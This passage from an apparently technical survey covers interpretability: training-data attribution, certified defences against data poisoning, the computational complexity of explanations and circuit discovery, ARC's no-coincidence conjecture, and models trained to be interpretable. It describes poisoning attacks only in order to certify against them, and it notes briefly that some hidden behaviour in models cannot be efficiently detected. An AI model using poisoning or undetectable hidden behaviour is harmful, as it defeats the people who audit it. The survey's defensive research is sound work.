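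Lee and colleagues also repeated the attribution with different random seeds on the same blocks of text. The rankings of single blocks were almost unrelated between runs, with correlations below 0.09. An accurate answer about one model may therefore be of little use for another model trained on the same data. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. When Lee and colleagues removed all worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. The test used the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed them partly to learn that format.

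### Examples that stand in for each other

Adding up separate influences can fail badly when examples are similar. Suppose a model learns a fact if at least one of two documents is in its training data, so that

f(w) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂).

At w₁ = w₂ = 1 both derivatives are zero, because either document alone keeps f at 1. The linear estimate therefore predicts that removing both documents changes nothing, but it changes f from 1 to 0. Tests on random subsets rarely reveal this error, because they seldom remove both documents.

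*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) raises this problem and includes higher-order terms. In the example, the second-order term is −(w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1), which gives the correct change of −1. Storing this term for every pair of n examples would take about n² numbers, so Gunn stores random summaries instead. The program repeats training many times, moving the data weights in random directions, and records how the final parameters depend on the distance moved. From these summaries it can later estimate how removing any small set would affect any measurement, including ones chosen after training.

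Gunn proves a bound on the error, provided that training is "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the extra computation grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε². The constants in the proof are large, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 require about 80,000 training runs.

The experiments used 500 runs of microgpt, a tiny language model that learns names. Gunn predicted its loss on "max" after removing all 18 names that contain an x from the training data, and the higher-order estimates were more accurate than the linear one. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the terms shrink quickly. The measured terms did, but this evidence comes from only one very small model, and nobody has shown that the same holds for large models.

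### Training on every data set at once

Certificates avoid this assumption because they guarantee only that the predicted class stays the same for every training set within k changes of the actual one. Researchers originally developed them for security against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) proves such claims by abstract interpretation, of which interval arithmetic is a simple case. Its tool, Antidote, runs the learning algorithm on a single symbol that stands for every version of the training set T with up to k examples missing.

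The paper's example has 13 numbers, each labelled black or white, and a decision tree with one yes-or-no question. The best question is whether the number is at most 10. Seven of the nine numbers that are at most 10 are white, so the tree classifies the input 5 as white. If up to two numbers may be missing, there are 92 possible training sets. Antidote first checks which questions could be the best for these sets, and finds that it is always the same one. It then bounds the share of white numbers among those that are at most 10, which is 5/7 if two white ones are missing and 1 if both black ones are. The tree therefore classifies 5 as white in all 92 cases, and Antidote shows this without training 92 trees.

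On a larger task, telling handwritten ones from sevens with 13,007 training images, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same if any 64 training images were removed, and left the other 62 undecided. Each proof took about 800 seconds and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. The trees used at most two questions per image and were right 97.6% of the time. With three questions, the more precise of Antidote's two versions ran out of time on every test image, even when only about 0.05% of the training images could be missing. The faster version never ran out of time, but it generally proves less.

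For networks trained by gradient descent, a guarantee requires bounds on the parameters. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value training could reach after a limited change to the data. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, if at most one number may be missing, θ lies between 0.3 and 0.9 after one step and between 0.54 and 1.53 after two. The prediction is certified if it is the same for all parameter values in the intervals, which is harder to prove than a claim about a fixed model. An interval also doesn't show which data point is missing, so the bound has to allow for a different one at each step. This doesn't widen the intervals in the example, but over thousands of steps it can make them too wide to be useful.

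### A vote of 35 to 15

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get a certificate without analysing training. They divide the training data into parts that don't overlap, train a separate classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. Suppose 35 of 50 classifiers vote "fracture" and 15 vote "no fracture". Adding or deleting one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After k such changes, "fracture" has at least 35 − k votes and "no fracture" has at most 15 + k.

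| Changes to the data | Fewest votes for "fracture" | Most votes for "no fracture" | Is "fracture" certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | Yes |
| 9 | 26 | 24 | Yes |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | Only if it wins ties |
| 11 | 24 | 26 | No |

"Fracture" is certain to win if 35 − k > 15 + k, which means k < 10. The certified number is therefore 9, or 10 if the rule for ties favours "fracture". The rule in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) awards a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival.

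The argument requires that changing one example doesn't move the others to different parts. Examples are therefore often assigned by a hash, a number computed from the example itself. But then editing an example can move it to another part and change two votes, so a certificate for nine additions or deletions covers only four edits. Training must also be deterministic, or a classifier whose part hasn't changed could still change its vote by chance.

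Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10. Each change can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so a guarantee against more than 500 changes requires over 1,000 classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each classifier trains on fewer than 60. That is enough to recognise many digits but would be far too few for most harder tasks, which is why the number for CIFAR-10 is so much lower. Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger certificate, but each classifier then learns from less data and makes more mistakes.

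Most of the extra computation happens at prediction time. Training 50 classifiers on a fiftieth of the data each takes about as long as training one on all of it, but every prediction requires running 50 networks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several classifiers, which improves the certificates but requires more training. Levine and Feizi also propose a version in which every classifier is trained on all the images but only its own part of the labels. This version loses less information, but its certificate covers only changes to labels.

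There may be no method much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the classifiers that vote learn from as little data as possible.

### What a certificate tells an interpreter

A certificate for nine deletions means that no set of nine or fewer training examples was necessary for the prediction. If we treat training examples as features, a set whose removal changes the prediction is like a contrastive explanation, and the certificate guarantees that every such set has at least ten members. This rules out explanations such as "the model made this prediction because of those three mislabelled images".

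An interpreter can often prove more about a specific set of examples. If a clinic contributed 40 images that all lie in six of the 50 parts, removing them changes at most six votes, and "fracture" still wins. A hospital could also assign images to parts by patient number, so that each patient affects only one vote. The certificate would then cover the removal of any nine patients, however many images each had.

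But an example can contribute without being necessary. The model in the two-document case learned the fact from those documents, yet it would still know the fact if either one alone were removed. Similarly, a model may need a thousand images of fractures but not any particular nine of them. A certificate doesn't show which of the remaining examples pushed the prediction towards "fracture", how strongly, or what the classifiers learned from them. It also covers only the winning class, so the number of votes can change while the certificate still holds.

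The certificate also applies only to the 50 voting classifiers, not to a single network trained on all the data. For a deep network trained in the usual way, an interpreter has to rely on estimates such as MAGIC's and check a few of them by retraining. With voting, the hospital can find out exactly how the vote would have gone without one patient by retraining only the classifier that saw that patient's images, which takes about a fiftieth of the original computation.

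## Why are formal explanations hard to find, and does one always exist?

Proved explanations, such as the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified, have so far covered only small networks. Better programs will handle larger ones, but some explanation problems may be hard for every program. Computational complexity theory is the study of such limits, and it sorts problems into classes by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

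### Four classes of problems

Suppose a loan model with 100 yes-or-no features rejects an applicant. A program can check whether changing a single feature would have led to approval by running the model 100 times, once for each change. This problem is in P, the class of problems that some program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

Suppose a model rejects an application with 100 features, and we want to know whether changing at most ten of them would have led to approval. If the answer is yes, running the model once on the changed application proves it. But finding that application may take very long, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100. This problem is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though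 nobody has proved it.

Suppose we want to know whether the refusal has a sufficient reason with at most ten features. Even a correct choice of ten features is hard to check, because the refusal must hold for all 2^90 combinations of values of the other 90. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ.

Counting how many of those 2^90 combinations lead to refusal is a problem in the class #P. It is at least as hard as checking a sufficient reason, since a set is sufficient exactly when the count is 2^90.

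A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) classified these questions for decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks with ReLU. Their decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

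| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the prediction | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions with a given prediction | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For example, a perceptron with binary inputs might predict 1 if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 7. An input of four ones gives 11, so the prediction is 1. To find the fewest features that can change this prediction, or the fewest that guarantee it, a program only has to sort the features by weight, because those with the largest weights matter most. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 6 and changes the prediction. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 keeps the sum at 8 or more, so these two features are sufficient, and no single feature is. Sorting doesn't help count the inputs for which the perceptron predicts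 1, which requires counting the subsets of 5, 3, 2 and 1 that add up to at least 7. Here, 6 of the 16 subsets do, but no fast exact method is known when there are many large weights.

A fast method can approximate the count for a perceptron to within a small percentage of its value. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks. Random sampling can estimate the share of completions to within a percentage point for any model, so the difference between perceptrons and multilayer networks matters mainly when that share is tiny.

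The table supports the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than decision diagrams and perceptrons. Each of those two is easier than the other for one of the questions, so the table does not rank them. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

### A reduction from street cameras

Theorists show that a problem is hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into it. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible while having a camera on at least one end of every street. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

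The translation turns the town into a network. Feature x_u is 1 if junction u has a camera and 0 if not. Each street between junctions u and v becomes a neuron

ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v),

which is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if all these neurons are 0, and otherwise 0. With no cameras it outputs 0, and the output changes only when every street has a camera. The smallest change to this input is therefore the smallest set of cameras. For four junctions in a row, A–B–C–D, the answer is B and C.

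A fast method for finding smallest changes in networks would therefore solve the camera problem quickly, and so every problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues use a more general translation of logical formulas into networks, but one hidden layer is enough here.

Depth can still matter. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification to show that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is easier with 6 layers than with 36. This result depends on an unproved assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

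### Models that vote

Many practical classifiers combine the votes of simpler models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that making the members smaller doesn't make such ensembles easier to explain. Using fewer members helps if they are decision trees, but an ensemble of just two linear models is still hard to explain.

An input ends at one leaf in each tree, and all inputs that end at the same combination of leaves get the same prediction. With k trees of m leaves each, a program has at most mᵏ combinations to check. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million combinations. A hundred trees with three leaves each also have 300 leaves in total, but they give up to 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, though a person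 might find the deep trees harder to read. The smallest sufficient reason is still hard to find even for a single tree.

Two linear models are hard to explain together because they can encode an exact sum. Suppose one predicts 1 if the weights of the selected features add up to at least 100, and the other predicts 1 if they add up to at most 100. If the ensemble predicts 1 only when both models do, finding an input for which the ensemble predicts 1 means finding a subset of the weights that adds up to exactly 100. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

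### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining a single prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats several kinds of explanation as the same task, which is to find a small set S of features whose value v(S) reaches a threshold. For a sufficient reason, the local value at an input x is the probability that a random input sharing x's values on S gets the same prediction as x. The global value is the average of this probability over all x.

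The table gives both values for the four-feature classifier that served as the counterexample to Shapley scores. The classifier outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other features are 1. All inputs are equally likely, and the local value is for the input (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Features in S | Local value | Global value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | 0.695 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.703 |
| 1, 2 | 0.750 | 0.719 |
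| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.813 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |

The local value falls before it rises, which can mislead the deletion algorithm. The global value never falls when S grows. Let p be the probability of class 1 given the features in S. Two random inputs that share these features get the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature to S splits p into several values whose average is p. Because the expression is convex in p, this split can raise the average agreement but never lower it.

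Removing features one at a time therefore finds a minimal global explanation. The printed pseudocode stops too early, as soon as any one removal would fail. For the argument to hold, it must continue until every removal would fail. Bassan and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if a finite data set stands in for the distribution of inputs. Even with a finite data set, the corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

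If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive explanation that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. For local contrastive explanations, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bound on this factor unless P equals NP.

These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the finite data set makes the problem much easier. The program only compares predictions on recorded examples, so its explanations aren't guaranteed to hold for other inputs. If no two examples have the same values for a set of features, that set passes automatically, because each example is compared only with itself. In a table of loan applicants, for example, the customer number alone would count as a sufficient reason for every prediction.

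There may also be many minimal global explanations. If S must fix every prediction with certainty, there is exactly one minimal set, which contains every feature that ever matters. Bassan and colleagues show that with a lower threshold, the number of minimal sets can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features. The algorithm returns one of these sets, and nothing in the definition makes it better than the others.

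Other global questions are harder. In *Why this and not that?* (2025), a global contrastive explanation must describe essentially all the differences between two classifiers. For classifiers written as logical formulas, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty depends on whether the explanation must hold on average over some data or in every possible case.

### Searching for circuits

Questions about the inside of a network follow the same pattern. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many of these questions for multilayer networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In the table, a circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

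| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons carry over another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
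| How many faithful circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | P | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal faithful circuit | P | Open |

A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one neuron whose removal makes the circuit's output wrong. To find such a circuit for a given input, a program removes neurons one by one until none are left. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at some step a removal must make the output wrong. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. The search is fast because each check is a single run on the input, but the other neurons in the circuit may all be unnecessary.

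Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some disappointing results in practice. Methods that remove one component at a time run in polynomial time, so they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones reliably. This may well explain why the circuits they find contain superfluous parts. Whether it also explains why circuits fail on new inputs is less clear, since a circuit tested only on samples can fail on other inputs even if it was easy to find.

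Adolfi and colleagues show that most of the hard questions stay hard even when the network's depth is small, and the same holds for several other quantities, such as the largest weight and the size of the circuit. They also rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, that come within any percentage of it that the user chooses, or that are right with high probability. These results do not rule out a fast algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, twice as large as necessary.

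Robustness to removal is an exception. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether removing any of 20 chosen neurons, alone or together, changes the output for a given input. There are about a million combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is. Researchers also don't yet know how hard it is to find a minimal circuit for a given input when the circuit's size doesn't matter.

### Does worst-case hardness apply to trained networks?

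A hardness result means no fast program works on every network. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles such as where to place cameras, and nobody trains a network to encode such puzzles. Trained networks might have structure that makes explanations easier to find.

Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say that the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which discovery methods returned unfaithful circuits or results that varied widely between tasks. But these experiments tested particular methods, and a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and call for research into what makes a model hard to explain in practice.

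Computationally hard questions can sometimes be answered in practice. Any NP-complete question can be rewritten as a logical formula, and modern solvers can often decide whether very large formulas can be satisfied. Researchers have used these solvers to compute provably correct explanations for tree ensembles. Adolfi and colleagues suggest the same approach for the circuit questions that are NP-complete. It would not work as directly for Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions, which may require an exponential number of calls to the solver.

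Neural network verification is also hard in the worst case, yet α,β-CROWN solved most of the problems in the 2026 competition. Hardness only means that a solver isn't guaranteed to finish. When a sound solver does finish, its answer is as certain as it would be for an easy problem.

Success on a benchmark doesn't show how computation grows with network size. Finding an explanation also takes many verifier calls, which is why explaining the prediction for a single traffic sign took hours in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The hardness results leave open whether a given trained network can be explained, but they show that a method that works on all trained networks must exploit something those networks have in common. Nobody has yet identified what that is.

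### Is there always a short explanation to find?

An unlimited search would still fail if no short explanation existed. A changed input that alters the prediction is a short proof that the prediction can change, but there may be no comparably short proof that no change alters it. If every true statement of this second kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a proof that a program can check quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, so some true statements about networks probably have no short proof.

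An explanation that falls short of a proof might still exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, we would expect there to be an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

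The conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits, which are built from gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. (These are circuits in the electronic sense, not parts of a neural network.) Such a circuit C turns a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits. Let Z(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time and reads both C and an advice string π, such that:

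- for every C with property Z, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The advice string serves as the explanation, since it can describe whatever structure in C is responsible for Z. For example, if C flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones, and a short string is enough to describe this.

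Property Z would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit without structure. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10^(−445).

ARC chose this property after simpler ones had failed. It first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could pass that test without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. With Z, random inputs help little, because finding a counterexample takes about 2ⁿ tries even in a typical circuit that lacks the property.

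### Reasons for and against the conjecture

Counting circuits supports the conjecture. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, there are at most about 2^231,000 such circuits, and a random function has property Z with probability about 2^(−1,500,000). If the circuits behaved like random functions, no circuit would be expected to have Z by luck. Circuits that do have Z, such as the bit-flipping circuit, must have structure that makes them behave differently.

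This argument assumes that random circuits resemble random functions. Hilton says the part of this assumption that ARC's conjecture requires is very likely true, because it follows from a much stronger conjecture about reversible circuits. He says ARC would have to abandon its conjecture if that part were false. He also points out that some coincidences happen for no reason. If there are 1,024 possible coincidences, each with a 1% chance, about ten will happen anyway.

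The count suggests that a reason exists, but not that it can be written down briefly or that a program can check it quickly. *No-coincidence* could fail on either point. *refuting NCP*, an informal note that considers other versions of the principle, argues that it should hold for many roughly compressible systems but not in general.

The conjecture also does not require an explanation to prove that a circuit has property Z, only to be evidence that Z is plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. It then has property Z with probability 1/e, or about 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits that have Z, and the only structure the advice can describe is that the first n bits stay the same. So the verifier will presumably accept the other 63% as well, even though they lack Z.

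This weakness is deliberate. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property Z, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because any logical formula can be turned into a reversible circuit that has the property exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable", but its construction gives the opposite.) ARC avoids this consequence by allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits.

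*amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This gives critics more to attack, since refuting a stronger version would refute either the original or the assumption, but it doesn't make the conjecture more likely. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has property Z by chance. Someone might still find a verifier that appears to work.

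ARC is interested in the conjecture because of neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one, and ARC believes that this too must have a complete explanation, though not necessarily one that people can understand. The conjecture doesn't imply this belief, since it covers only one property of one kind of circuit. But ARC says it might give up the belief and change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false, unless it failed for a reason unrelated to explanations.

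Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice string exists, not that anyone can find it. ARC hopes to avoid the search by building up the explanation during training, which requires access to the training run. Someone who receives only the finished network lacks that access, and cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can detect some kinds of hidden behaviour.

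## Can a model be trained so that explanations of it are easy to check?

Hardness results apply to whole classes of models, but engineers can choose which models to train. To make a model easier to explain, they can add a penalty to the error that training minimises, or restrict which models training can produce. Barbiero and colleagues compared these approaches in small controlled experiments, using the conditions of their Standard Interpretable Model. Models trained with penalties met the conditions only approximately, and only on data like the training data, whereas models with the conditions built into their architecture met them for all inputs.

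### Sparse decision trees

People can read a decision tree if it has few leaves, so a common objective is to minimise

error + λ × number of leaves,

where the error is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong and λ is the price of a leaf. Suppose one tree has 5 leaves and an error of 0.10, and another has 9 leaves and an error of 0.08.

| λ | Tree with 5 leaves | Tree with 9 leaves | Better tree |
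|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 | 5 leaves |
| 0.002 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.08 + 0.018 = 0.098 | 9 leaves |

The trees tie at λ = 0.005, because four extra leaves lower the error by 0.02, or 0.005 per leaf. A strict limit on the number of leaves can select trees that no value of λ would. For example, a tree with 7 leaves and an error of 0.095 scores worse than one of the other two at every λ, but a limit of 7 leaves would select it from the three.

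Most programs grow a tree greedily, adding whichever question helps most at each step, so they can miss a much better tree. If the label is x₁ XOR x₂ and all four inputs are equally common, asking about either feature alone leaves the error at 0.5. A greedy program may therefore stop at a single leaf. With λ = 0.01, that leaf scores 0.51, while a tree with four leaves makes no errors and scores 0.04.

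A proof of optimality guarantees that no tree built from the available questions scores better on the training data, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. The proof also gives a lower bound on the training error of a tree of any given size. If 0.15 is the lowest possible score at λ = 0.01, a tree with L leaves has an error of at least 0.15 − 0.01L. So no tree with five leaves or fewer has an error below 0.10, and a tree without errors needs at least 15 leaves.

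There are far too many trees to list, so programs obtain such proofs by branch and bound, as neural network verifiers do. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.15 with λ = 0.01. The program can rule out large families of trees:

- Trees with 15 or more leaves cannot score better, because the leaves alone cost 0.15.
- If 3% of the examples have the same features as others with a different label and every tree must get them wrong, the program can also ignore trees with 12 to 14 leaves.
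- If three finished leaves already misclassify 12% of the examples and the rest of the tree is undecided, every way to complete it has at least four leaves and scores at least 0.16.
- With 1,000 examples, a question that separates two leaves must correct at least 10 of them, or removing it would improve the score.

Once the program has searched or ruled out every family, the best tree it has found is optimal. A higher λ shortens the search by letting the program rule out more trees, but the worst-case search time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

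Decision trees also need features that mean something to people. Barbiero and colleagues point out that images and text don't meet this requirement, since a test on a single pixel, for example, explains little.

### Networks that output their own reasons

A neural network can learn to name the features that fix its prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained networks that output a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. During training, the network runs again with these features fixed and the others changed. The loss is

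prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × sum of the scores.

The faithfulness loss penalises the network if its prediction changes in the second run, and the last term keeps the reason short. For images, Bassan and colleagues changed the pixels outside the reason with an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes that alter the prediction.

| Images | Change in accuracy | Pixels in the reason | Predictions that survived the attack |
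|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | +0.15 points | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.96 points | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | −4.7 points | 0.5% | 80.9% |

Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, but each explanation then takes a fraction of a millisecond. On ImageNet, the comparison methods took about two minutes or more per image.

A failed attack does not prove that a reason is sufficient, but a verifier can check with one query whether a set of pixels proposed by the network is sufficient. Showing that the set is also minimal takes further queries. The deletion algorithm, by contrast, needs a query for every pixel.

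The short reasons for images may also reflect robustness more than the importance of particular pixels. Training against attacks makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so fewer pixels need to stay fixed. When Bassan and colleagues instead set the other pixels of MNIST digits to zero, the reasons grew to 24% of the image and accuracy fell by 1.26 points. These reasons preserved 97% of predictions, compared with at most 46% for sets that other methods found in normally trained networks. In two language tasks, the reasons contained 29% to 54% of the text, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

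### Additive models

Additive models make it possible to prove that a reason is as short as possible. The score is b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), with a separate small network fᵢ for each feature, and the model predicts class 1 if the score is at least 0. Suppose a model has four features and its score is 3, and freeing the features to vary can lower the score by up to 0.5, 1, 1 and 2.8. Freeing the three features with the smallest effects lowers the score by at most 2.5, so the remaining feature is a sufficient reason by itself. If the deletion algorithm frees that feature first, the score can fall to 0.2, so the algorithm has to keep the other three.

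The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* therefore sorts the features by their largest possible effect. A verifier bounds each effect by analysing one small network at a time, and narrows the bounds until the order is clear. A binary search then finds how many features can be left free. The table compares this method with the deletion algorithm, which tested the features in order of sensitivity.

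| Data | Smallest reason | Time | Deletion algorithm's reason | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The paper's claim to be faster thus fails on the home-loan data, although the reasons there are shorter.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ from sampled points. When the researchers replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took only five to seven seconds. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting reasons on CREDIT and 25% on the home-loan data. A curve may dip sharply between two samples, so an explanation may need a proof even when every part of the model can be plotted.

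These models are simple because they exclude interactions between features, so no additive model can compute XOR, where the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* lets small groups of features share a network, but even this makes finding the smallest reason as hard as it is for general networks. The paper avoids this difficulty by using a stricter test, which lets a feature take different values in different groups at the same time.

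In the paper's example, the score is f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃), and x₁ and x₃ are fixed at 1.

| Value of x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The actual score is always 1, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient reason. The stricter test rejects them because of the impossible case in the last row. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way. But the stricter test lets the program bound each group separately and use a solver to choose the smallest set that passes. Any set that passes is a sufficient reason, but a smaller sufficient reason may exist.

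The paper also describes an exact method for models whose groups overlap little. Across nine benchmarks, it reports much higher accuracy than plain additive models achieve and smaller reasons than the deletion algorithm finds.

### Bilinear layers

Interactions are easier to analyse if they involve only pairs of inputs. Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums, (w · x)(v · x), instead of applying ReLU to one. Any output that adds up such neurons can be written as

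xᵀBx = Σ μᵢ (qᵢ · x)².

The table B, which comes directly from the weights, has a coefficient for each pair of inputs. The qᵢ are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and μᵢ is the strength of each. For example,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

so a neuron that multiplies two inputs compares the size of their sum with the size of their difference.

This form also gives a short proof about simplified versions of the layer. If we keep only the strongest directions and every μᵢ we discard lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the output changes by at most 0.02 times the squared length of x. The bound holds for every input and requires no search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues that analyses bilinear layers to extract circuits from the weights.

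A bilinear layer has three weight matrices and a simple ReLU layer has two, so with the same number of neurons the bilinear layer has about 50% more weights. The decomposition also covers only one layer at a time. Two layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and ten layers can multiply 1,024. In a transformer, the attention layers between them apply softmax, which doesn't fit this form. A direction with hundreds of entries also doesn't necessarily mean anything to a person.

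### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits readable by removing most of a transformer's connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step, gradually lowering the share of non-zero weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model with similar overall performance.

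The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size.

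However, they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple, and they spent about a day on each. They also tested the circuits on samples, with the other nodes set to their means, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They did not attempt a proof, though fewer connections should make it easier for a verifier to compute bounds.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether individual weights in such models have a clear purpose. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs that tried to identify these places in the text. To pass, a program had to satisfy three conditions:

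- Restoring the weight only where the program applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it only elsewhere had to undo at most 25%.
- The program could apply to at most half of the text.

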